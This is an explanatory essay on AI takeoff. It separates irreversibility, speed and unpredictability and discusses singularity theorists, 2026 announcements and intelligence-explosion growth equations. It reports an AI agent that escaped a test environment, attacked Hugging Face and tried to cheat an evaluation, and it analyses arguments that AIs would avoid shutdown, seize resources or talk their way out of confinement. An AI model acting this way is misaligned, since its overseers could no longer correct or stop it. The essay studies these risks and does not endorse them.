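# Irreversibility, speed and unpredictability in arguments about AI takeoff

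## What irreversible, fast and unpredictable mean

An AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to AI far beyond that level, or the social transformation that accompanies that transition. The starting point is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Some writers set a slightly lower bar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, counts a system as AGI once it can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The end point is superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

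Many accounts of takeoff rely on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so progress accelerates. The loop is not strictly necessary, because ordinary work by human researchers might also produce very large leaps, according to the introductory website AISafety.info. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it actually want. Much of the worry about takeoff is that alignment might fail and nobody could repair the failure afterwards.

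People who call such an event a "singularity" associate the word with different properties. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) lists the irreversibility or uncontrollability of technological progress among the word's usages. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) defines it in terms of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Some of the definitions AISafety.info collects are based on how little anyone could know about minds far above the human level. Irreversibility, speed and unpredictability are separate properties, and an argument may depend on only one of them.

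### Irreversible for whom, and at what cost

A change is irreversible if it eventually puts a previously available state or set of options out of reach, or within reach only at prohibitive cost. The cost condition matters because every change is irreversible in the literal sense that time runs one way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) starts from this difficulty in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, and suggests that reversibility is a continuum and that the useful question is what restoration would cost. People can often restore developed land, at considerable expense, but they cannot restore the dead. Reversibility also depends on how the act is described. If a government builds a highway in May, the other uses of that land in May are lost forever, but a later government can still tear up the road.

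The IPCC's *Annex I* (2023), the glossary of the UN climate panel's synthesis report, defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the timescale of interest. This definition excludes human repair, which Sunstein counts. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* includes both, defining reversibility as the extent to which effects would fade if people stopped sustaining them, plus the extent to which people could undo them by trying.

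Whether a change caused by AI is irreversible may depend on who is trying to reverse it. A dictator can restore free elections even when his subjects have no way to do so. Similarly, a change that AI systems or their owners could undo at will might be irreversible for everybody else. A related term, "point of no return", means the time after which those trying to change the outcome can no longer do so, which may come before any visible catastrophe. "Lock-in" is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

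None of this makes a change bad. Sunstein's example is the loss of a wisdom tooth, which is permanent, but hardly anyone takes special precautions against it. An irreversible change justifies precautions only if it is for the worse and large enough to matter.

### Fast compared with what

Speed is how much changes per unit of time, judged against the time that people and institutions need to respond. The best-known classification, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses only the clock time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The chapter summary *Superintelligence 6* notes that these classes matter because they affect which responses might be feasible.

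But feasibility depends as much on who is responding as on how much time they have. An eighteen-month takeoff, which is moderate in Bostrom's terms, would give an engineer time to patch a system many times, but a body that reports once a year would publish only one report. This has already happened on a small scale. Sarma and colleagues recall that the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed two interim updates that autumn because capabilities had advanced too quickly for its annual cycle. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns more generally of challenges that arrive far faster than human institutions are designed to handle.

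Speed is also different from discontinuity, which is a jump well above the previous trend. If some measure of AI ability doubled every month for a year, it would rise about four-thousandfold without departing from its trend. Someone who plotted the first few months could predict the rest correctly and still have no time to respond. If a measure that normally grows by 2 per cent a year instead grew by 20 per cent in one year, that would be a discontinuity equal to about nine years of ordinary progress, but most institutions could absorb it.

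In climate science, the IPCC's *Glossary* defines abrupt change as change substantially faster than the typical rate in the system's own history, which leaves open how quickly anyone can react. In the AI debate, people often use "slow" and "fast" to describe both discontinuity and speed, although a takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast. A discontinuity mainly causes problems for forecasters who extend trends, while high speed makes it harder to respond even with a perfect forecast.

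*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) argues that takeoff speed refers to the growth of the AI's intelligence, not to the changes people notice around them. It also argues that a hard (that is, fast) takeoff would disrupt the world less than a soft one if the first systems are correctly designed. Speed is not harmful in itself, but this argument depends heavily on the design being correct, and a fast takeoff leaves little time to discover that it isn't.

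Diffusion, the spread of an existing capability through the economy and society, has its own speed. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when widely used products contain it; and when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between them can be long. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch, but signing up for a chatbot requires far less change than reorganising a factory around one. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 could both be right.

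Some observers worry in particular about rapid capability gains combined with slow diffusion, because people outside the laboratories would see little of the progress until a company decided to release something.

### Unpredictable to whom, and in which respect

That case also shows why unpredictability must be defined relative to an observer. It is how widely the outcomes could vary, given what a stated observer knows at a stated time. A capability jump that one laboratory's staff have watched develop for months may surprise legislators, so calling it simply "unpredictable" or "predictable" leaves out whose knowledge is meant.

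A claim that something is unpredictable should also specify what can't be predicted, which could be when it will happen, by what path, or where it will end. Someone can know one of these without knowing another. Voters often know the date of an election years ahead but not who will win. A patient with a terminal illness may know that it will be fatal but not when.

Published AI forecasts are mostly about timing, and they have changed a lot. Sarma and colleagues compare surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. Between the two, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. More data might not settle the matter, since people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same evidence often disagree sharply. So the timing was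 hard to predict, at least for those respondents in those years. A survey about dates cannot show whether the end state is equally hard to predict.

### Four cases outside AI

Ordinary events show that the three properties come apart.

When people clear most of a forest, the remaining fragment holds more species than it can support, and the surplus dies out over time. Ecologists call this surplus an extinction debt. *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups* (Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues, 2016) fits a model of this decline to 385 observations from 43 studies. It estimates that an isolated remnant of 10 square kilometres takes 351 years to lose half of its surplus bird species, although the first disappears within ten years. Even in a remnant of 1,000 square kilometres, the first loss comes after only about 32 years. The end state is much easier to foresee than the timing,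 and earlier estimates of how long the process takes ranged from a few years to thousands. After the forest is cleared, people can still forestall the loss by restoring the habitat before species start to disappear. The point of no return comes later, at a different time for each species, and may pass without any dramatic event.

The Flash Crash was the opposite in almost every respect. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell by more than 5 per cent in five minutes and regained nearly all of it in the next 90 seconds, according to *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (Schapiro, 2010), a speech by the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Professional traders did not foresee the crash or understand it while it was happening. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, reports from the SEC's interviews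 that prices were moving so fast that traders could not tell whether the figures on their screens were real or a data fault, so many of them stopped trading. With fewer buyers, shares fell further. Procter & Gamble was down 23 per cent in one minute and 36 per cent in the next. The event lasted less than half an hour, but investigators spent three months assembling and analysing the share-trading data.

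The exchanges chose to reverse much of the damage. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 60 per cent or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. Schapiro (2010) explained this rule to Congress five days later in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. A sale at 59 per cent below the earlier price stood, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that many trades at badly depressed prices were not cancelled. Some sellers therefore did not recover their losses, even though the index recovered. Small investors who had left standing instructions to sell if a share fell below a set price were especially exposed. The crash triggered an estimated $2 billion or more of these orders, and Schapiro calculated that if they had been filled at 10 per cent below the day's closing price, the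 investors would have lost over $200 million.

A controlled demolition is fast and irreversible but almost entirely predictable. Engineers choose the day, place the charges and clear the street, and the building is rubble within seconds. The owner may build a copy later, but most of the money spent on the original is lost. Changes in fashion are slower, much harder to predict, and reversible. Nobody can say with confidence how wide trousers will be in fifteen years, but the old width can return because the patterns and cloth are still there.

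| Case | Speed | Foreseen? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction after habitat loss | Slow | Yes, apart from timing | No |
| Flash Crash of 2010 | Fast | No | Largely |
| Controlled demolition | Fast | Yes | No |
| Changing fashion | Slow | No | Yes |

There are six ways to infer one of these properties from another, and the table has a counterexample to each. A fast change can be reversible, like the Flash Crash, or predictable, like the demolition. An unpredictable change can be slow and reversible, as in fashion, and an irreversible one can be slow and predictable, like the extinction of forest birds. The table has no case that is both unpredictable and irreversible, but such cases are common (fatal road accidents, for example), and people who fear an AI takeoff usually have this combination in mind. The properties can occur together, but an argument that they will has to give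 a reason for each.

### Removing one property at a time

A reader can test whether an argument depends on one of the three properties by removing that property, keeping the other two, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. This works for warnings, growth models, forecasts and policy proposals.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes two reassuring arguments that in effect remove speed. In one, an existential catastrophe is not credible because AI progress is narrow and gradual. In the other, society without a fast takeoff has time to observe, debate and respond to early signs of AGI. The change could still be unpredictable and irreversible in both cases. Time to respond is a real benefit, but the first argument doesn't establish its conclusion, because slow processes can also pass a point of no return. With extinction debt, people have decades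 to restore a forest, but the birds still die out if nobody does it. To show that gradual progress is safe, the argument needs a further premise, that people will recognise the danger and act on it while they still can.

An event that was fast and unpredictable but reversible would be something like a larger Flash Crash. It could be very expensive, and some victims would never get their money back, but people would still be able to change the rules afterward.

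The crash also illustrates a limitation of the test. Afterwards, the exchanges began to pause trading in any of the larger shares whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, so that traders could regroup and work out what the share was worth. The pause removes speed and also some of the unpredictability, because speed caused part of the confusion. When one property causes another, removing the first while holding the second fixed is a thought experiment, and a policy that really slowed things down might achieve more than the test suggests. A conclusion can also be true even if the inference to it fails. A slow takeoff might well turn out safe for reasons other than its slowness.

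## The singularity, from Vinge's horizon to the announcements of 2026

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a turning point in technology is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark describes accelerating progress and something close to irreversibility, because the familiar form ends, but it does not mention thinking machines.

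The remark may also assert unpredictability, depending on how seriously one takes the mathematics. Near an essential singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value instead of settling towards one. Elsewhere in the obituary, Ulam describes von Neumann's views of the future as "a sort of analytic continuation" of history, after the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were right, but he was wrong to expect another calamity almost immediately after it. Ulam does not connect this description to the remark about the singularity, though a reader could take the singularity to be the point where such forecasts stop working. He also does not say whether he or von Neumann used the word.

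The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since these activities include designing machines, it could design better machines that would design better ones in turn, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion, but his argument doesn't specify how long each cycle would take. If every new design needed ten years of building and testing, people would have plenty of time to observe the process. Good also left open whether people could control the machine, which the feedback loop alone doesn't determine. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

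In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected people to create intelligence greater than their own within thirty years. It might come from computers that were "awake", large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. This intelligence would then drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent beings in even less time. Vinge compared this with evolution. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection allows, but people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such experiments much faster still would begin a period as different from the human past as people are from other animals.

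Vinge then moves from speed to irreversibility and unpredictability. The change might come in the blink of an eye, as a runaway that nobody could hope to control, and it would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Even the researchers who triggered it might not expect it. Most of the reasoning before this passage supports only the claim about speed, but people still quote the passage, which may be one reason the three properties are so often treated together.

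Later in the essay, Vinge separated speed from strangeness. He called a mind that works like a human one but a million times faster "weakly superhuman". It would get through a year of thought in about half a minute, and Vinge thought that such a mind, if imprisoned, could eventually talk its way out of any confinement. But it would still think in a human way, so a person with enough time could presumably follow its thoughts. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. So speed alone could be enough for people to lose control, but the claim about discarded models seems to require a strongly superhuman mind.

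On irreversibility, Vinge wrote in his abstract that the human era would end. He thought nobody could prevent this if it was possible at all, because a country that outlawed advanced automation would only ensure that somebody else got it first. People could still set the initial conditions, as one might before starting an avalanche. He later sounded less certain in *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005), where he listed the singularity as the third of several scenarios and admitted that it was "a little extreme".

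In *Reinventing humanity*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil (2006) made irreversibility part of the definition of the singularity, which he described as a future period in which technology changes so quickly and profoundly that human existence is "irreversibly altered". This wording presents permanence as a result of speed and depth, but the Flash Crash was fast and largely reversible, so permanence would have to come mainly from the depth of the change. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, which might be hard to undo. Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Welcome to the singularity*, notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have also called such a merger eventually necessary, as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. If so, avoiding an irreversible loss of control would itself require an irreversible step.

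Kurzweil thought the approach to the singularity was predictable, and he expected human-level AI around 2029 and the merger of human and machine intelligence around 2045. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he compares the singularity's growing influence to the way a black hole disturbs matter and energy as they accelerate towards its event horizon.

In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing, including light, can escape. People outside therefore cannot see in. A traveller crossing the horizon of a very large black hole may notice nothing special. As a metaphor, the event horizon combines unpredictability for those outside with irreversibility for those inside, and it doesn't require a sudden change. Writers on AI mostly use it to convey unpredictability, but it also implies irreversibility.

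### Three schools with one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) lost patience with how discussions of the singularity mixed different ideas, so he sorted the ideas into three schools, including his own, and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
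| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which has produced all progress so far, and the future will be far stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind can predict a superhuman one, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and intelligence surges to a superhuman level before it reaches physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

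The core claims support one another. If each advance in technology speeds up the next, technology should eventually become good enough to improve intelligence. Better minds would then speed up technology further, and what they made would probably be strange.

The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, the forecast conflicts with the strong horizon claim, under which nobody can predict what such minds would do. It also conflicts with the strong explosion claim, because minds that run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons should far outpace the old curve. Yudkowsky's examples cover only these two conflicts, but the strong horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other. Anyone who says that the feedback loop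 will produce superintelligence before it hits physical limits is predicting what minds smarter than people will achieve, which is impossible under the strong horizon claim.

The first school is therefore about speed, and its strong form also claims predictability. The second is about unpredictability, and the third is about speed again, possibly with a discontinuity. None of the three includes irreversibility in its definition. A runaway feedback loop might end a day after it began if the machine let its operators switch it off, which is another form of Good's condition. A member of any of the schools who concludes that the change is permanent needs a further premise about how the AI or its owners would stop others from undoing it.

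Yudkowsky also objected to definitions from which nothing follows. He believed a school of thought needs premises and a conclusion. The Extropians, a movement of technological optimists, once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Such a time may well exist, but Yudkowsky asked what would make it interesting apart from the definition.

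Within the third school, the philosopher David Chalmers later made a similar distinction in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He separated an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, from a speed explosion, in which each generation designs a faster one. Either could happen without the other, although they would combine well. According to the summary on the forum LessWrong, his practical conclusion is that the first AIs need to be built with the correct values. That advice applies to a slow explosion too, since the first machines' values would still persist if each generation passed them on, though there might be more chances to correct them.

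### Can anyone see past the horizon?

The strong horizon claim is that people cannot know anything about the future after AI surpasses them. The argument for it is that this future will depend mainly on what the AI does, and only someone at least as intelligent as the AI could know what it would do. If this were true, most arguments about takeoff would be pointless, including the alarming ones.

Yudkowsky's illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Someone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot consistently predict a stronger one's moves in a complex game like chess. Simple or forced positions are exceptions. In noughts and crosses, for example, even a child can predict that a perfect player will block an opponent who has two in a row.

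But the weaker player can often predict the result. An amateur playing a grandmaster has little idea what the twentieth move will be but can be almost certain of losing. The argument goes from "nobody can predict the actions" to "nobody can predict the outcome", which does not follow.

Yudkowsky developed this reply himself. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) asks what people believe about Kasparov when they think he is a brilliant player but can't predict his moves. Yudkowsky answers that they expect the game to end with Kasparov winning. A companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), compares a strong player with a random one. Suppose an amateur assigns well-calibrated probabilities to Kasparov's possible moves. A machine that picked its moves at random with those same probabilities would be just as hard to predict at each move, but much easier to beat. Uncertainty about an intelligent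 opponent is therefore different from uncertainty about dice. Yudkowsky later called the first kind Vingean uncertainty. As people's estimate of an agent's ability rises, they become less sure of its exact actions and more sure that it will get what it wants.

Mathematics has recently provided a real case. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers that an unreleased model had written, addressing more than 370 open problems. Someone who had followed these systems might have expected a stronger model to solve open problems, but could hardly have predicted the arguments it would use. People can also check some results that they could not have found. In July, AI produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, according to 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet. A counterexample to this conjecture may take decades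 to find, but checking one takes only algebra. Kahn reports that mathematicians are expected to need months or even years to work through and understand the 722 papers. Needing more time is a much milder problem than Vinge's horizon.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the horizon argument more formal in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defines unpredictability as people's inability to precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know the objectives. He proves by contradiction that a superintelligence is unpredictable in this sense. If a person could predict its every decision, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, but by assumption the superintelligence is smarter.

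This result is too weak to support the strong horizon claim. Someone who cannot predict all of a system's decisions may still predict many of them, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. The proof also assumes that the predictions arrive in time. A person who needed a year to work out each of a machine's moves could predict every one correctly and still lose any timed contest against it. In that case, the machine would be unpredictable in practice only because of its speed.

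Still, the narrow result matters for safety, because the steps themselves may cause harm. If residents know that a new motorway will reach the coast but don't know its route, they cannot tell whose houses will be in the way.

The chess example has another weakness. Everyone knows what a chess program is trying to achieve, because its designers fixed the goal and the rules define a win. People may not know a superintelligence's goal or have thought of most of its possible moves. If they knew only that it would succeed, they could conclude only that the future would be good by the AI's own standard, which they might not know.

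One reply is that some aims are useful for almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom generalised it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent usually cannot pursue its goal once it is switched off, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to keep running. It also has a reason to acquire energy, materials, money and computing power, because they widen its options. An observer who did not know the agents' ultimate goals could therefore still predict that many of them would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for simplified decision problems. In environments with certain symmetries, the best strategies for most possible reward functions keep more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

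These predictions are conditional. The theorem is about perfect optimisers and a count over possible goals, but training does not pick goals at random, and developers try to produce systems that accept correction. An agent with a modest goal and a deadline might want very little. Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom warned that an agent with these motives might still be hard to predict, because it could find means that no human had considered. The reply therefore shows that people can make conditional predictions about minds more capable than their own, but not that a superintelligence would seize resources. These predictions bear directly on irreversibility, because if an AI resisted shutdown and controlled enough resources to succeed, the change would be permanent for everyone else.

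Unpredictability and irreversibility conflict here, because the claim that nobody will be able to undo the arrival of superintelligence is a prediction about the period after it. If that period were absolutely unpredictable, nobody would have grounds for expecting the change to be permanent or bad, or for preferring one set of initial conditions to another. A writer who warns that the loss of control will be final therefore can't also claim that nothing beyond the horizon can be predicted.

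Vinge didn't keep to this limit on prediction either. He predicted that confinement would fail, that human extinction was possible, and that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at very high bandwidth and might copy and merge parts of themselves. He listed symptoms that people should see beforehand, such as the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, and said that improvements in computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s if the singularity was not coming. He also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Some of these statements may be wrong, but a person with no view past the horizon could not make them.

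It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that detailed models of society after superintelligence deserve little confidence, while a few coarse predictions, most of them conditional on its goals, may hold. How far ahead someone can predict also depends on who they are. Vinge wrote "from the human point of view", and two of his four routes to superintelligence involve people becoming more intelligent. Those people would be able to predict further ahead than unaided people, as might people with capable AI advisers, if they had good reason to trust the advice.

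### The announcements of 2026

In 2026 several prominent people in the technology industry announced that the singularity had begun. Musk said so in January and again in July, Altman in July, and the founders of the payments company Stripe in August. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said the same in October. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said instead that humanity was "in the foothills". Kahn thinks that whether the singularity has begun may be a matter of interpretation, and the reports of Altman's remark support this.

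Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The quoted remarks do not define the term, and journalists defined it differently, so readers of different reports could take him to be claiming different things. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes a threshold at which AI can improve itself, leading to rapid progress that may be hard to control. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) defines it as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, combines superhuman intelligence with a pace of development that people can hardly predict or control.

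Altman's other remarks suggest that he mainly meant speed. According to 新智元, he described everything as growing in one wild exponential, with no single moment that feels like a tipping point. This fits his June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, which argued that the transformation would be gradual and that each new capability would become routine. But an exponential curve looks the same from every point except in scale. If there was no tipping point, July 2026 can be "the moment" only by comparison with something not growing exponentially, such as how fast people and institutions adapt.

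He was less consistent about the other two properties. He predicted that the result would be "hugely positive", but in the same interview he said that this was another decisive period in which the curve could go one way or the other. That would make the outcome uncertain and leave people with a choice. Yet in 2025 he had written that humanity was already past the event horizon, which, taken literally, means there is no way back. Perhaps he meant only that the process had started.

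Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that it is hard to say what evidence would count against the gradual version. If the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, anyone can treat each new AI capability as another sign that it has arrived.

Altman's remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was trying to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, did not accept this as proof of a singularity. He said an escape would be one part of it, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. These models were working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

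Jackson is right that the incident was not a permanent loss of control. OpenAI's researchers had not anticipated the path, but they were able to end the episode. His requirement that the AI choose its own goals is more doubtful. If a system pursued a task by a route nobody expected, and nobody could stop it, it would matter little to the people affected that a human had assigned the task.

Some critics were more explicit about irreversibility than Altman was in his interview. 新智元 cites a Bloomberg opinion piece that warned of a permanent loss of control over the pace of development once AI can design, train and repeatedly improve its own successors. It adds that protesters against OpenAI mainly feared a process that nobody could pause once it had started. Evidence of fast progress doesn't show that there is such a point of no return. To show that, one would need to know who could stop the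 training runs, and whether they would still be able and willing to do so.

Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, were unusual in giving an exact date. They wrote to investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st", though they acknowledged that the term was fuzzy. The company told Kahn that its figures had shown unusual and sustained jumps since January. The number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled, and new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year, the largest increase it had recorded. The median new customer of 2026 earned 50 per cent more revenue than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

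These figures suggest a discontinuity, at least among Stripe's customers, and a change in who starts companies. The Nasdaq Economic Institute analysed census data and found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The institute attributes this to AI agents doing work that founders would otherwise hire someone to do. This is evidence of rapid diffusion, but it has little bearing on unpredictability and none on irreversibility, since small companies often close.

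The most detailed version is Clark's (2026) lecture to economists and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok on 17 October, published in *Import AI 477*. He defines the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up, and says that 2026 brought convincing evidence that it has begun. For the past half-century, most countries have needed more and more researchers while each researcher's productivity fell. Clark thinks AI is changing this. Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, and AI systems have contributed core insights to solutions of long-standing mathematical problems. Researchers have also used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment.

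The evidence fits a definition based on pace, although a tenfold increase in code does not mean a tenfold increase in useful research. Clark wants his audience to expect and prepare for faster progress, and speed alone is enough to justify that. His lecture is titled *Inside the Event Horizon* and quotes Vinge's sentence about discarding models, but his argument does not depend on the metaphor or the quotation. He predicts that science as a whole will accelerate, bringing great wealth and perhaps great peril, and that people can share the benefits if they show foresight and restraint. This conflicts with the lecture's title, because restraint would be useless to someone who had already crossed an event horizon.

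Anthropic had published a model of the next four years a month before the lecture. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) traces how AI might affect the US economy by 2030. The model treats jobs as bundles of tasks, and its inputs include how many tasks AI can do, how widely people adopt it, how much it does without human help, how much it raises productivity and how quickly displaced workers find new occupations. Anthropic's interactive companion page, *What will our economic future look like?*, credits Clark with direction of the project and presents three scenarios.

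| Scenario for 2030 | US GDP | Compared with no AI | Workers' share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% | 45.2% |

In the modest scenario, AI's effect is about the same as the internet's and is hard to see in the national statistics. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but most of that work is still done without it. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year and the wages of knowledge workers fall by more than 10 per cent relative to an economy without AI. The extreme scenario would probably require AI that repeatedly improves itself, and rapid adoption.

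The gap of about $10 trillion between the first and last rows fairly reflects how little the economists claim to know. They list the scenarios without saying how likely each is. This unpredictability is real, but it is an ordinary kind that better data may soon reduce. Better data would not help if people truly had to discard their models. Anton Korinek, the lead author, says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities increase and spread, although unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

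The scenarios contain almost nothing about irreversibility. Anthropic notes that the model omits catastrophic risks and policy responses, so it cannot be used to judge whether a society could recover from a bad outcome or would act to prevent one. Some of the economists who reviewed it thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest case understated what is already visible in the data, and more than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress itself. Clark uses "singularity" to mean this acceleration.

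All three scenarios are compatible with Clark's announcement, since diffusion can lag well behind capability. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) discusses the lecture alongside an IMF staff note, which says that infrastructure and adoption will shape the economic gains. The note is a reason not to infer rapid economic transformation from rapid progress in the laboratory, but it doesn't rebut the claim about laboratory progress itself.

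Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more dismissive and called talk of a singularity speculative, according to IT之家. This is a reasonable complaint about the word, but it doesn't change how fast proofs are being produced. For Vinge, though, the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence rather than pace. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. Stripe's sign-ups would not have met his standard, but the mathematical results come closer, because AI systems have solved problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

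## Growth equations for an intelligence explosion

Good argued that machines could design better machines, but he left open how long each round of design would take. Researchers have since tried to work out the speed by writing the loop as an equation. The most common one is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r determines how much a more capable system speeds up further progress.

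If r is 0, capability has no effect on its own growth, and A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a factor of 2^(r−1). For example, if r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and all the later ones together take three more. A therefore passes every finite level before two years are up. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical asymptote, a line it never crosses. Mathematicians call this a singularity, a much narrower meaning than any of those in the 2026 announcements.

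The date of the asymptote is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1.

| r | Time to the asymptote if the first doubling takes one year |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | No asymptote |
| 1.01 | 145 years |
| 1.1 | 15 years |
| 1.2 | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 2 years |

One reason to doubt that r is above 1 is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones built this into a growth equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

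L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working on the same problem at the same time often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0, because people find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of researchers, A can't keep growing exponentially.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains how recent models derive an asymptote from this rather pessimistic equation. They let A measure the computational efficiency of an AI system that does research as well as a person. A fixed amount of computing power C can then run C times A researchers, so every gain in efficiency also adds labour. Replacing L with CA gives A a total exponent of 1 + λ − β, which is r. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and there is an asymptote. If β is instead 0.8, meaning that ideas get harder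 to find a little faster, r is 0.9 and growth is slower than exponential.

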